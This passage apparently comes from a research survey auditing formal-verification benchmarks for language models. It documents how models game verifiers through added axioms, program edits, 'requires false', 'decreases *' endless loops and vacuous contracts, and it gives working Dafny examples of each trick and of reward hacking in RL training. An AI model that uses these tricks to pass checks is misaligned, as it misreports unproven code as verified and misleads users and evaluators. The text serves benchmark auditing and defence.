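The rejected samples also seem to have ended without another try. For most models, the share of samples that failed the checks and the share that used up all ten verifier runs add up to 100%. The checks therefore rescored finished outputs. Their effect varied by model. For GPT-5.6-terra on the AutoVerus tasks, about 18 samples passed the verifier but failed the checks and roughly 329 passed both, so the checks removed at least 5% of the samples the verifier had accepted. The share may be higher, because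 the analysis leaves out samples that failed the checks on tasks the model solved in another sample.

Figures for other systems are harder to interpret. The 12.4% of candidates that Lynette discarded in AutoVerus includes some that changed the program or its contract. AlphaVerus, which translates Dafny programs into Verus, combines fixed rules with a model that filters out cheating, according to Strelbytska and colleagues, but this doesn't show how often the filter rejects anything. Yang and colleagues told the models in VeruSAGE-Bench not to cheat and gave them a checker to run before finishing, so the headline rates, up to 94% for Claude Opus 4.5, are already filtered.

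### Invented axioms in Lean logic problems

In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) studied invented axioms directly, though on logic puzzles rather than programs. They tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 problems, each with premises in English and a conclusion to prove or refute. The model had to write the premises as Lean axioms, so banning axioms would have made the task impossible. But this meant the model could also add the conclusion as an extra axiom instead of proving it.

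When the models wrote the axioms, theorem and proof in one go, the researchers found no systematic gaming. They tried to provoke it by telling the model which answer to prove, sometimes with a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. The models mostly reported failure when they could not find a proof. A language model judge classified 95 of the 124 wrong answers as coming from faithful translations. The hint may have made a difference, since 17 of the 29 unfaithful cases came from runs that included it.

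The result changed when the researchers had the model write the axioms and theorem first, then prove the theorem in a separate step without altering either. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs (about 12%), while DeepSeek-R1 did so only once. The judge classified 105 of GPT-5's cases, and in 59 of them the new axiom was the conclusion itself. On problems where GPT-5 added axioms in only some runs, those runs took more attempts on average than the others (2.06 against 1.31), which suggests that it added axioms after attempts without added axioms had failed.

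At least one of these 107 cases is not a false success. GPT-5 added the conclusion as an axiom and got the proof accepted, but then answered "uncertain" because it recognised that the axiom was illegitimate. The low rate in the single-step version also does not prove that the translations were faithful. Kim and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 sometimes mistranslated a premise in a way that made the theorem easy to prove, and that their judge could miss such errors.

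### The effect on recent success rates

DafnyBench, AxDafny, the vericoding benchmark and several newer projects already search for bypass constructs, so closing this loophole may hardly change recent success rates. The evidence supports this for the strongest models. Claude Opus 5 solved all 40 *TLA-Verus* tasks in both translations with the checks in place, and 99.3% of the AutoVerus tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 797 of the 849 VeruSAGE tasks under similar checks. Even if it could have passed the other 52 with `admit()`, its unchecked rate would have been only six percentage points higher.

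Cheating could inflate the success rates of weaker models much more. Under the same coding-agent setup, o4-mini solved 17% of the VeruSAGE tasks, so an unchecked run could have shown a rate almost six times as high. There is no evidence that it would have, but both the GPT-5 results and the Verus guide suggest that models use these constructs mainly when a proof without them is too hard. Reliable checks are therefore most important for low success rates on difficult benchmarks.

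The conclusion also depends on whether a program enforces the ban. Models may break a ban that is only an instruction in the prompt, as the cryptographic project and the two-step logic problems show. If a benchmark relies on the verifier's verdict alone, as VerifyThisBench does for its pass rate, a ban elsewhere is no reason to expect a small drop.

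## Edits to the program or its specification

A model that cannot prove the program it received can edit the program or its specification until verification succeeds. The submission then needs no `assume` or trusted function, so a search for bypass constructs finds nothing. Such edits are easiest to recognise in annotation completion, where the model should only add proof hints. DafnyBench is the main case because several groups have reported scores on its 782 programs with different safeguards against edits.

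The benchmark gives models many opportunities to change the program or its specification, deliberately or accidentally. Loughridge and colleagues removed the hints without marking where they had been, and asked models to return the complete program. An average file has about 1,900 characters, and its hints about 260, so most of what the model writes is text it should copy exactly.

### What the 2024 rule covers

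The rule that Loughridge and colleagues set in 2024 protects the `requires` and `ensures` lines and bans `assume false` and `{:verify false}`. Their prompt went further and told the model, "Do not ever modify the given lines." But the rule does not cover the statements of the program itself. A model that received `OddSum` without its invariants could return this:

```
method OddSum(n: int) returns (total: int)
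  requires n >= 0
  ensures total == n * n
{
  total := n * n;
}
```

Dafny accepts the edited file, the contract is intact, and the program is correct. It would be a good answer in vericoding. But the task here was to find invariants for a particular loop, and the edit avoids that entirely, so anyone who already uses that loop still has no proof that it works.

A contract can also change while its `requires` and `ensures` lines stay the same, because those lines often refer to functions defined elsewhere in the file. One DafnyBench program is a binary search with the precondition `requires sorted(a)`. If a model rewrote `sorted` to be false for every array, no caller could ever meet that precondition. If a sorting method had the postcondition `ensures sorted(a)` and a model rewrote `sorted` to be always true, the postcondition would hold for any array, sorted or not.

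Loughridge and colleagues illustrate cheating with two files, one for each banned construct. They give no example of an edited program and don't report how often any model tried to edit one.

### Later scores and their conditions

When Bursuc and colleagues reran the benchmark in 2025, the best single model reached 89.2%, up from 67.8% the year before. They report using the original prompts and evaluation metrics with ten attempts, so the 2024 rule presumably applied, and they mention no additional comparison of the program text. The original prompts ask for a whole file, so this rerun lacked the marked blocks that protect the specification in their vericoding tasks.

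Bursuc and colleagues did change some conditions. They doubled the limit on output length and allowed up to three retries when an attempt reached it. They also ran four of their seven models on only part of the benchmark, although the best one, Claude Opus 4.1, attempted all 782 programs.

*DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) reached 86.2% with an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The system removes invariants that Dafny cannot prove, gives the model eight general proof hints, and rejects any file in which the program has changed. Breen and colleagues then solved 725 programs, or 92.7%, with their system AxDafny and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They report this as 6.5 points above the best earlier result, which they take to be DafnyPro's, but it is only 3.5 points above Claude Opus 4.1's score.

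| Source | Model | Attempts | Score | Safeguard against program edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loughridge and colleagues | Claude 3 Opus | 10 | 67.8% | Instruction in the prompt |
| Bursuc and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.1 | 10 | 89.2% | Instruction in the prompt |
| Bursuc and colleagues | Seven models combined | 10 each | 96.8% | Instruction in the prompt |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 | 86.2% | Comparison with the original program |
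| Breen and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 92.7% | Instruction and review by a language model |

The run with the strictest safeguard has the lowest of the later scores, but it also used the oldest of the later models. The runs also differ in the number of attempts and the help each system provides, so the safeguard's effect cannot be isolated from the table.

### Stripping the hints and comparing the rest

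Banerjee and colleagues attribute the problem to having a model regenerate the whole file. Asking for the hints alone would avoid it, but they consider this difficult when a program has nested loops or needs assertions in several places. They also write that DafnyBench's own checkers miss corner cases and do not reliably detect changes to the program.

The paper's example is a loop that moves the small values in an array towards the front. The variable `a` goes up by one each time the loop moves a value, while `b` scans the array until it reaches `n`. The original program starts with `b := a+1`. The model changed this to `b := a` and added the invariant `a <= b <= n`.

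That invariant would fail in the original program if `a` equaled `n`, because `b` would start at n + 1. The reference solution handles this case with a more complicated pair of invariants. The edit removes the case, but it can also change the result. Suppose the array is [1, 5], `a` starts at 0, `n` is 2, and the loop moves values of 3 or less. The original loop skips the 1 and leaves `a` at 0. The edited loop reaches the 1, swaps it with itself and raises `a` to 1.

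DafnyPro detects such edits with a "diff-checker" built on Dafny's parser. The checker removes hints, such as invariants and assertions, from the model's file and compares the rest with the program the model received. It rejects the file if they differ.

If a model returned `OddSum` with its two invariants restored, stripping them would leave exactly the original program. The one-line version would fail because the loop is missing. An extra precondition or a rewritten `sorted` should also fail, because neither is a proof hint. The check rejects every change outside the permitted hints, so it does not need a list of known tricks.

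This is filtering in the loop, because the check runs on every attempt before Dafny does. In the published pseudocode, a rejected file does not count towards the limit of ten attempts. If the real system works the same way, a model that edits the program gets an extra try, and the 86.2% is slightly higher than it would be if every rejection used up an attempt.

Banerjee and colleagues say that cheating inflated success rates in earlier work, but they don't say by how much. They report how much three other changes added to their own score, but they don't count the files that the diff-checker rejected or report a run without it. They mention cheating while explaining why earlier rates were lower than theirs, but cheating would have raised the earlier rates and narrowed the gap.

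### Paired rates from a newer model

*SEVerA* (2026) describes a system that builds AI agents and verifies that they obey formal rules, one of which forbids changes to the Dafny program. Unlike the DafnyPro work, it reports for each method both the share of programs that verified and the share that verified and also matched the original's syntax tree.

The table includes results on HumanEvalDafny, a smaller set of programming exercises translated into Dafny. The DafnyBench figures come from *Dafny Program Verification on DafnyBench (test)* and the HumanEvalDafny figures from *Dafny Program Verification on HumanEvalDafny (test)*, both pages on Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results. The "baseline" row presumably refers to DafnyBench's own procedure of retrying with error messages.

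| Benchmark | Method | Raw rate | Filtered rate | Points lost | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.1% | 68.7% | 2.4 | 3.4% |
| DafnyBench | DafnyBench baseline | 84.0% | 81.6% | 2.4 | 2.9% |
| DafnyBench | SEVerA without its rules | 84.8% | 79.2% | 5.6 | 6.6% |
| HumanEvalDafny | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.8% | 73.7% | 3.1 | 4.0% |
| HumanEvalDafny | DafnyBench baseline | 87.9% | 86.9% | 1.0 | 1.1% |
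| HumanEvalDafny | SEVerA without its rules | 88.9% | 84.8% | 4.1 | 4.6% |

All the HumanEvalDafny percentages are consistent with a set of 99 programs, so the drops there would be three, one and four programs. Under the column definitions in *SEVerA*, both rates are shares of all programs, although one sentence in the paper could wrongly suggest that only 73.7% of the accepted files preserved the program.

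The same comparison would probably lower a rate published under the 2024 rule by less than this. The raw rates count every file that verifies, so they may include files with an altered `ensures` line, which Loughridge and colleagues would already have rejected. If the DafnyBench shares applied to the 2024 result anyway, it would fall from 67.8% to between 63% and 66%. But nobody has counted how often Claude 3 Opus edited programs, and it may have done so more often than a model released more than a year later.

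Edits can be much more frequent than the successes they account for. Wizwand lists a violation rate of 10.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on DafnyBench, but the comparison lowered the model's score by only 2.4 points, presumably because most of the edited files had failed verification anyway.

With its rules in force, the full SEVerA system solved 89.1% of DafnyBench with no violations. Without the rules, it solved 84.8% before filtering. In the simple model of repeated attempts, filtering in the loop can recover some lost successes but cannot raise the success rate above the raw rate. The rules therefore probably changed how the agents worked, as well as which files counted.

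### Programs that did not compile

DafnyBench also contained an error that made models look worse. Banerjee and colleagues found that 70 of the 782 programs did not compile in the form the models received. The complete originals were fine, but the script that removed the hints had introduced errors.

In one example, an invariant ran over three lines. The script deleted only the first line, which began with the word `invariant`, and left the other two as stray text between the loop's condition and its body. If a model kept every given line, as instructed, and just added new invariants around this fragment, Dafny would report a syntax error before trying to prove anything.

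Banerjee and colleagues used their parser to remove the hints properly. Fixing the 70 programs raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 3.58 points (28 programs) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 3.96 points (31 programs). These increases are about as large as the losses from program edits in the previous table, so correcting an old score for edits alone could make it less accurate.

Some models succeeded on damaged files. If 70 programs did not compile, only 712 did, yet the seven models that Bursuc and colleagues tested on the original dataset solved about 757 between them, so at least 45 of those successes must have come from damaged files. AxDafny's 725 successes would include at least 13 such files, unless Breen and colleagues used a corrected copy.

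Such successes are not necessarily cheating. In the example above, a model could restore the missing first line, which would turn the stray text back into an invariant. It would not have changed any given line, and it would have had half the answer from the fragment. In other files, the model may have deleted the fragment, which violates the literal wording of the prompt but does not change the intended program. A comparison with the damaged file would count these repairs as violations, so an auditor has to repair the benchmark before rescoring stored outputs.

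### What AxDafny's checks let through

Breen and colleagues tell their model not to modify the program, but their mechanical checks only compare contracts and search for bypass constructs. The submission must contain every original `requires` and `ensures` clause, and it may add new ones so that the model can write contracts for helper lemmas. They leave everything else to the second language model, which checks for tricks such as rewriting a predicate to be always true.

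Suppose a model adds the line `requires false` to `OddSum`. Dafny's *Specifications* explains that multiple `requires` clauses on one method combine into a single precondition, which Dafny assumes when it verifies the body. The combined precondition is now always false, so Dafny accepts any body. Both original clauses are still present, so the submission passes the contract check, and it contains none of the banned constructs.

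As Breen and colleagues describe the system, only the reviewing model could then stop the submission. It might well do so, because `requires false` is conspicuous. The clause `requires n == 0` would be easier to overlook, and it also passes the contract check while reducing the task to a single input. If another method in the file called `OddSum`, Dafny would reject the call unless it could prove the new precondition there, but if no other method calls `OddSum`, this check never happens.

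It is also unclear from the description whether the check compares contracts method by method or pools all the clauses in a file. With pooling, a model could move `ensures total == n * n` from `OddSum` to an unrelated helper method that returns n times n, and the clause would still appear in the file. Matching each clause to its method would prevent this, and requiring the original methods' contracts to stay identical would also rule out added preconditions. Both changes would still allow the model to add lemmas with their own contracts.

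Breen and colleagues say that a solution must not alter the `requires` or `ensures` clauses, which would rule out both tricks, but the mechanical check enforces a weaker condition. They do not report how many files the reviewer rejected or how it performed on files with deliberate cheats.

The reviewer is also the only safeguard after generation against changes to the program itself, such as `b := a` or the one-line `OddSum`. AxDafny solved 51 more programs than DafnyPro, but this lead would disappear if 7% of AxDafny's successes contained program edits that the reviewer missed. There is no evidence that they did, and the reviewer makes it less likely that the rate was as high as SEVerA's was without its rules. An independent group could settle the question by running the diff-checker on the 725 accepted files.

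Rules about edits can also affect scores when nobody cheats. In AxDafny's standard DafnyBench setting, the model may only add proof hints, and GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning solved 88.9% of the programs. When Breen and colleagues also allowed new lemmas and propositions, the same model solved 92.0%. Extra lemmas are a normal part of a proof, so the 3.1-point difference reflects a different definition of the task. A strict comparison that permitted only invariants and assertions would reject every solution with added lemmas.

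### Evidence from C programs

LiveFMBench has the most detailed count of such edits, although its programs are in C. Xu and colleagues collected 270 older programs and 360 newer ones from a 2025 verification competition. Each contains at least one assertion that the verifier, Frama-C, must prove. As in DafnyBench, the model rewrites the whole file, so it can change the code or the assertion.

Xu and colleagues tested 15 open models. They called an output faithful if its syntax tree matched the original program's and it kept every original assertion. The table gives the average success rates for a single attempt, with and without the unfaithful outputs.

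| Programs | Models | Raw rate | Filtered rate | Points lost | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | No separate reasoning stage | 23.7% | 17.9% | 5.8 | 24% |
| Older | With reasoning stage | 38.1% | 30.8% | 7.2 | 19% |
| Newer | No separate reasoning stage | 4.6% | 3.0% | 1.6 | 35% |
| Newer | With reasoning stage | 12.4% | 10.2% | 2.2 | 18% |

Xu and colleagues report a drop of about 20%, which corresponds to the share removed in the last column, not a drop in percentage points. The mean share removed is 21% across these averages and those for 5 and 32 samples.

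Many of the removed outputs may have been careless rather than false. Xu and colleagues say that the changes usually had little effect on what the program did. Even their main example of cheating is not clearly cheating. The model replaced an assertion that every element of an array is 0 with one that permits a 1 wherever the element's index, divided by 65,536 and rounded down, is greater than 250. The array has fewer than 100,000 elements, so this condition is never met and the two assertions are equivalent.

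The edit still made the proof easier. An earlier loop in the program would set an element to 1 under that condition, and the verifier had to prove that the condition was never true. The model avoided this step by copying the condition into the assertion. Xu and colleagues are right to reject the output, because that step was part of the task, but for this program the property it proved was true and no weaker than the original.

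How often a model edits files is a poor predictor of how far its score will fall. On the newer programs, Llama 3.3 70B edited the program or specification in 34% of its outputs and lost 93% of its successes, while Qwen3-Coder did so in 42.5% and lost only 16%. Llama seems to have succeeded almost only when it made such edits, while most of Qwen3-Coder's edits were in files that failed anyway. An audit therefore has to examine the accepted files, because a count of edits across all outputs could overstate or understate the loss.

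Xu and colleagues conclude that models with a reasoning stage are more faithful, and the group averages support this. The pattern is weaker within individual models. Of the four models tested both with and without the reasoning stage, two (DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus and GLM-4.6) changed the files more often with it, on both sets of programs.

The 20% figure does not apply directly to DafnyBench. The models tested on C wrote their answers without seeing the verifier's errors, and most of them solved few of the newer programs. No earlier check had screened their raw successes for edited contracts or assertions, either. On DafnyBench, the same kind of comparison removed only 3% to 7% of a stronger model's successes, but the C results suggest that the share removed could have been larger for weaker models.

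An evaluator can also prevent edits by restricting where the model may write. Xu and colleagues tested AutoSpec, a system that locates the places where annotations belong and asks the model to fill them one at a time. It raised Llama's single-attempt success rate on the older programs from 4.3% (after filtering) to about 51%. Much of that gain probably came from AutoSpec's use of feedback from the verifier, but errors in the assertions also became much less common. For DafnyBench, the same approach would require telling the model where hints may go, which Loughridge and colleagues deliberately avoided because it would make the task easier.

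## Proofs of empty or impossible contracts

A model that writes its own contract can choose one that every program meets. The verifier will then accept the proof without an `assume`, a trusted function or any change to the task. This can also happen by accident, for instance when a prompt never asks for a postcondition.

### Why an empty contract always passes

A contract permits output y for input x if the precondition is false for x or the postcondition is true for x and y. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, write this rule as Pre(x) ⇒ Post(x, y). A contract therefore permits every output for every input if no input meets its precondition or every output meets its postcondition. Dafny accepts all of the following methods, although each returns 7 for any input.

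```
method Impossible(n: int) returns (total: int)
  requires n >= 0
  requires n < 0
  ensures total == n * n
{ total := 7; }

method AlwaysTrue(n: int) returns (total: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures total == n * n || total != n * n
{ total := 7; }

method NoPostcondition(n: int) returns (total: int)
  requires n >= 0
{ total := 7; }
```

No number is both negative and non-negative, so Dafny has no case to check in `Impossible`. The postcondition of `AlwaysTrue` holds for any pair of numbers. `NoPostcondition` also has a postcondition that always holds, though less obviously, because Dafny treats a missing `ensures` clause as `ensures true`.

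As with `requires false`, Dafny rejects any call to `Impossible` that the program could reach. It allows calls to `AlwaysTrue` and `NoPostcondition`, but it verifies the caller using only their contracts, so it can prove nothing about the returned number. Dafny still checks for termination and crashes, which has some value in a longer program.

Listing the axioms behind a Lean proof doesn't expose an empty contract, because a theorem about all natural numbers below zero has a valid proof whatever it concludes. An evaluator can use the verifier to look for empty contracts instead. If Dafny can prove `false` from the precondition alone, no input satisfies the precondition. If Dafny can prove the postcondition for an arbitrary output, without using the program's code, the postcondition rules nothing out. If either proof fails, the contract may still have that flaw, because the solver can miss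 a proof that exists.

A small edit can make a contract empty. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes a model's edit to a Verus lemma about the set of whole numbers below some bound. The lemma should have proved that the set is finite and that its size equals the bound. The model deleted the keyword `ensures`, which turned both claims into extra preconditions. Anyone using the edited lemma must therefore have already proved both claims.

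### Programs that never return

A program can also meet a demanding contract by running forever. Many verifiers prove only partial correctness, which means that if the program finishes, its result meets the postcondition. The documentation for Gobra, a verifier for Go, has an example function that loops forever and has a postcondition that it returns 0. Gobra accepts the function, and also accepts a caller that relies on that result.

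Dafny normally rules this out. As Dafny's *Termination* explains, the programmer or Dafny itself has to find a quantity that shrinks with every pass through a loop and cannot shrink forever. In `OddSum`, that quantity is n − k. The annotation `decreases *` switches off this requirement:

```
method OddSum(n: int) returns (total: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures total == n * n
  decreases *
{
  while true
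    decreases *
  {
  }
  total := 0;
}
```

After a loop, Dafny assumes that the loop's condition is false. Here the condition is `true`, so the assumption is a contradiction, and Dafny can prove anything after the loop from it, including the postcondition. The contract is still the original, good one, but the method never returns a result. Replacing the loop with the single statement `total := OddSum(n)` would also pass verification, because Dafny would assume the postcondition of the inner call.

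The 2024 DafnyBench rule would accept this file, because both contract lines are intact and neither banned construct appears. An evaluator can reject a `decreases *` that the task did not contain. Banning every `decreases *` would be too broad. Dafny's tutorial uses it for a program that halts on every input only if the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem in mathematics, is true. The tutorial also mentions programs meant to run forever, such as one that processes a continuous stream of data.

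Dafny's rules make misuse of `decreases *` fairly easy to spot. Dafny allows the annotation on loops and compiled methods but not on functions or lemmas, so a model cannot use it to fake a lemma. A method must also carry the annotation in its header if it contains a loop marked `decreases *` or calls a method marked that way. If a benchmark lets the model write only the method's body, the model cannot add the annotation to the header.

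The documented cases come from Verus, which used to accept endless loops in ordinary code. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* describes a function meant to return the largest number seen so far at each position in a list. The model wrote a sensible loop to compute these numbers but no invariants to prove them correct. Just before the final `result`, it added `loop { assert(true); }`, and Verus accepted the file. Removing that line would have made the program correct, but Verus could not have verified it without the missing invariants.

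Verus has since changed its default to require a `decreases` clause for loops and recursive functions in executable code, according to *Lightweight termination checking* in the Verus guide. The guide describes this as a lint, or routine warning check, because it assumes that everything a function calls also terminates. The attribute `exec_allows_no_decreases_clause` turns the check off, so a search for bypass constructs in Verus should include it.

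This change complicates the rescoring of older Verus files, because a current release rejects both endless loops and legitimate older proofs that have no `decreases` clause. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* describes a dataset that shrank from 7.7 million verified programs to 6.9 million when the researchers moved to a newer Verus release. The smaller figure includes programs that no longer passed until a model added termination arguments and updated library names. The loss of about 10% is not a count of endless loops, because some of the discarded programs may have needed only a termination argument that the model failed to find.

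### A pipeline that did not ask for postconditions

The largest published gap between code that a verifier accepts and code with a meaningful contract comes from a system designed to produce correct Python code. *Dafny as Verification-Aware Intermediate Language for Code Generation* (Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula, 2025) presents a chatbot that turns a user's request into a Dafny specification, describes it back to the user in plain language, and then writes a program and proof. Once Dafny accepts the result, a compiler translates it into Python, and the user never sees any Dafny.

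The paper's opening example, which asks for an efficient method to compute a number sequence, has a strong contract. Its postcondition requires the result to equal a simple recursive definition of the sequence. By contrast, the benchmark instructions, as far as the paper prints them, ask for a method signature, the original description, and a `Main` method containing the user's test cases as `expect` statements. The accompanying worked example has no `ensures` clause. Dafny assumes that an `expect` statement is true during verification and checks it only when the program runs, so the proof does not cover the test cases either.

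Vempaty and colleagues reused the example word for word with Claude Opus 4.7 and drew ten samples for every problem in three sets of Python exercises. They counted how many accepted files contained any postcondition, and how many passed their reference check, which requires a postcondition to mention a predicate or function from the specification.

| Benchmark | Samples | Accepted by Dafny | Accepted files with any postcondition | Accepted files that pass the reference check | Samples that pass the tests |
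|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,640 | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% | 92.6% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 2,280 | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% | 63.4% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 10,550 | 92.2% | 10.9% | 2.3% | 55.2% |

(Vempaty and colleagues also give 10.6% for postconditions on LiveCodeBench. That figure leaves out 26 files that had a postcondition but failed before the tests could run.)

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted files had no postcondition anywhere, so their proofs did not concern the answer. At most the remaining 5.3% had a meaningful contract, because a file counts as having a postcondition even if its only one is on a helper method or is always true.

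Most of the programs nevertheless passed their tests. On HumanEval, 94.2% of the files without a postcondition passed, compared with 80.2% of those with one. The same pattern appears on the other two benchmarks. The model may have written postconditions mostly for harder problems, so the pattern doesn't show that writing one harms the program.

How much acceptance overstated success depends on what acceptance is taken to mean. If it means that the program works, the overstatement, judged by the tests, was a factor of 1.07 on HumanEval, 1.5 on LeetCodeDataset and 1.7 on LiveCodeBench. A stricter set of tests for HumanEval lowers the pass rate to 77.4% and raises the factor to about 1.3. The factor is at least 19 on HumanEval and at least nine on the other two if acceptance is taken to mean that Dafny has proved the answer right.

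In 2025, Li and colleagues reported a 77% success rate on HumanEval. Dafny accepted solutions for 144 of the 164 tasks, and 127 of these passed all the tests. Removing vacuous proofs would not change the success rate, because it counts working Python programs, but it would affect their claim that a Dafny proof supports each program's correctness.

### What the reference check measures

Vempaty and colleagues estimate a roughly fortyfold gap between acceptance and their reference check, ranging from 36 to 52 across the benchmarks. That figure depends heavily on how the check works.

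Suppose a method has postconditions E₁, …, Eₙ. Let Preds(S) be the set of predicates and functions that the specification file S declares, including any files it imports, and let Ids(Eᵢ) be the set of names that appear in Eᵢ. The check accepts the method if and only if

n ≥ 1, and for some i there is a p in Preds(S) that is also in Ids(Eᵢ).

In practice, a script parses the file, collects the names and looks for a match, which takes less than 10 milliseconds. It never asks what the postcondition means. The original `OddSum` would fail, because `ensures total == n * n` mentions no predicate or function, although this is the strongest contract the method could have. The following version would pass if the specification file declared `Correct`:

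```
predicate Correct(n: int, total: int) { true }

method OddSum(n: int) returns (total: int)
  ensures Correct(n, total)
{ total := 7; }
```

Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of mistake. They designed the check for their own system, VCG, in which one agent writes a specification file and another writes a program that must refer to it. A missing reference there is a good sign of an error. But Li and colleagues did not prompt the model to follow this convention.

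However, most of the fortyfold gap doesn't depend on the convention. On HumanEval, Dafny accepted 1,625 files, of which 86 had a postcondition and about 31 passed the reference check. Missing postconditions account for a factor of 19, and the stricter rule accounts for a further factor of just under three. On LiveCodeBench, the factors are about nine and five. Nobody has reported how many of the postconditions that failed the reference check were as good as the one in `OddSum`.

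The prompt is the most likely reason for the missing postconditions. Its example had none, and Opus 4.7 usually left them out too. Vempaty and colleagues think this explanation is plausible, but they did not isolate the prompt from the choice of model or from other features of the pipeline. Rerunning the pipeline with one `ensures` line added to the example would be an easy test. Their results with VCG also fit this explanation. Before they made the check part of VCG's repair loop, it rejected about 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted, compared with about 98% of the files from the reproduced pipeline. The two systems differ in many other ways, so this is only weak support.

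The fortyfold gap measures how much more a reader might infer from the word "verified" than the pipeline required Dafny to prove. It isn't a rate of cheating, because the model broke no rule and its proofs are valid for the little they cover. The gap can't serve as a correction factor for DafnyBench or the vericoding benchmark, where the task supplies the contract. Benchmarks such as VerifyThisBench, where the model writes its own contract, are more exposed to vacuous contracts, but there is no count of them among VerifyThisBench's successes.

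Passing the reference check doesn't guarantee a correct program either: between 11% and 15% of VCG's fully verified Rust solutions failed hidden tests.

### Vacuous examples in training and test data

Researchers often use accepted files as examples to teach models to write more, so a few vacuous proofs can lead to many more. Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024) saw this happen with AlphaVerus, a system that translates Dafny programs into Verus in repeated rounds, using each round's accepted translations as examples for the next. When they turned off the filters and ran the system on 100 DafnyBench programs, one translation at first used `assume(false)`, and the model was soon using it in every program. After they blocked that statement, the model used trivial specifications and a setting that permitted endless loops.

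The full system had three filters. Fixed rules searched for known tricks, including trivial preconditions. A language model compared each translation with the Dafny original. Another model tried to satisfy the new contract with a deliberately useless program, such as one that always returns an empty array, and the system discarded the translation if Verus accepted that program. With all three filters on, Aggarwal and colleagues kept 247 translated programs, now known as Dafny2Verus.

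When Yang and colleagues wanted to use Dafny2Verus to test their EXVERUS system, they found that many of its tasks still had preconditions and postconditions that were always true. An always-true precondition is harmless by itself because it only means that the method accepts every input, but an always-true postcondition leaves almost nothing to prove. They had a language model judge every program five times, with slightly different prompts, and kept the 67 tasks that passed by majority vote.

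It is tempting to conclude that 180 of 247 tasks, or 73%, were vacuous. But Yang and colleagues do not say how many tasks they started with, and they report no measurement of how often the judge was wrong. They also give no success rates for the tasks they rejected, so the effect on a published rate is unknown. It could be large. With simple retries, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 49 of the 67 remaining tasks, or 73%. If the judge had removed 180 tasks and the model could have passed all of them, its rate on the whole collection would have been 93%. (Their results table calls the 67 tasks "DafnyBench", so a reader could easily mistake these rates for scores on the original 782 Dafny programs.)

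Vacuous contracts are also a problem in reinforcement learning, where a model tries many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Huang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach small models to write contracts for existing Dafny programs. An answer earns 0.05 points if it contains a readable Dafny file, another 0.15 if the file compiles and 0.30 more if it verifies. The last 0.50 depends on how many wrong outputs the contract rules out.

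Under these rules alone, a model that writes `ensures true` can earn 0.50 points without ruling out any wrong outputs. A serious attempt that compiles but fails verification earns 0.20. Training compares answers in groups of eight. If seven serious attempts fail this way and one answer is vacuous, the group's average is about 0.24, so training pushes the model towards the vacuous answer because it scored above average.

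Huang and colleagues therefore give no points to trivial contracts such as `ensures true` and `requires false`, or to answers that use `assume` or change the program. In the same group of eight, the average falls to 0.175, and the serious attempts now score above it. They tested removing the points for verification and removing the points for ruling out wrong outputs, but they didn't test removing this safeguard, so its effect on the final models is unclear.

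They also do not describe how the safeguard recognises a trivial contract. If it checks only for those exact clauses, it would miss the postcondition of `AlwaysTrue`, which would still earn 0.50 points.

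## Generated contracts that say too little

A contract can rule out some wrong results and still allow others. The method below takes a collection of lists and should return one of the shortest.

```
method ShortestList(s: seq<seq<int>>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  requires |s| > 0
  ensures exists i :: 0 <= i < |s| && |r| == |s[i]|
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |s| ==> |r| <= |s[i]|
```

The `ensures` lines fix the length of the result, `|r|`, but don't require the result to be one of the lists in `s`. If `s` is [[1, 2], [3]], the contract permits [9]. The missing line is `ensures r in s`. This example is a Dafny version of a model-written Verus contract that Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe in *VerusEval*. The program behind such a contract may well return the right list, but a program that returned [9] would also pass verification.

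### Soundness and completeness

One way to judge a generated contract is to compare it with a reference contract for the same task. Let P and Q be the generated precondition and postcondition, and P₀ and Q₀ those of the reference. Wang and colleagues ask Verus to prove four implications:

| Property | Implication | What a failure suggests about the generated contract |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | P₀ ⇒ P | It excludes inputs that the reference allows |
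| Soundness | Q ⇒ Q₀ | It permits outputs that the reference excludes |
| Completeness | P ⇒ P₀ | It allows inputs that the reference excludes |
| Completeness | Q₀ ⇒ Q | It excludes outputs that the reference permits |

A sound contract is at least as strong as the reference, and a complete one is no stronger. A contract with both properties is equivalent to the reference. The contract of `ShortestList` is complete but unsound, because [9] meets Q and not Q₀. Contracts that say too little fail soundness. (Some researchers, including the creators of the VeriContest benchmark discussed below, use the two words the other way round.)

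### Accepted files in VerusEval

Wang and colleagues had four systems write contracts and proofs for 762 Verus tasks, 450 of which came from the vericoding benchmark. Two of the systems, AutoVerus and VeruSAGE, normally prove contracts they are given, so the researchers adapted them. They tested 18 configurations, using five models and two prompt styles, and collected 13,716 files. Verus accepted 7,134 of these, and 7,081 of the accepted files contained the function the task was about.

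They then applied three checks to the accepted files. They looked for vacuous contracts, tested each contract on correct outputs, wrong outputs and invalid inputs (about 15 cases per task), and ran the comparison with the reference.

| Files remaining | Number | Share of accepted | Share of all files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by Verus | 7,081 | 100% | 51.6% |
| Not rejected by the input-output tests | 5,409 | 76.4% | 39.4% |
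| Passed every available input-output test | 4,749 | 67.1% | 34.6% |
| Passed those tests and proved equivalent | 3,000 | 42.4% | 21.9% |
| Passed all three checks | 2,995 | 42.3% | 21.8% |
| Passed all three, counting incomplete checks as passes | 3,291 | 46.5% | 24.0% |

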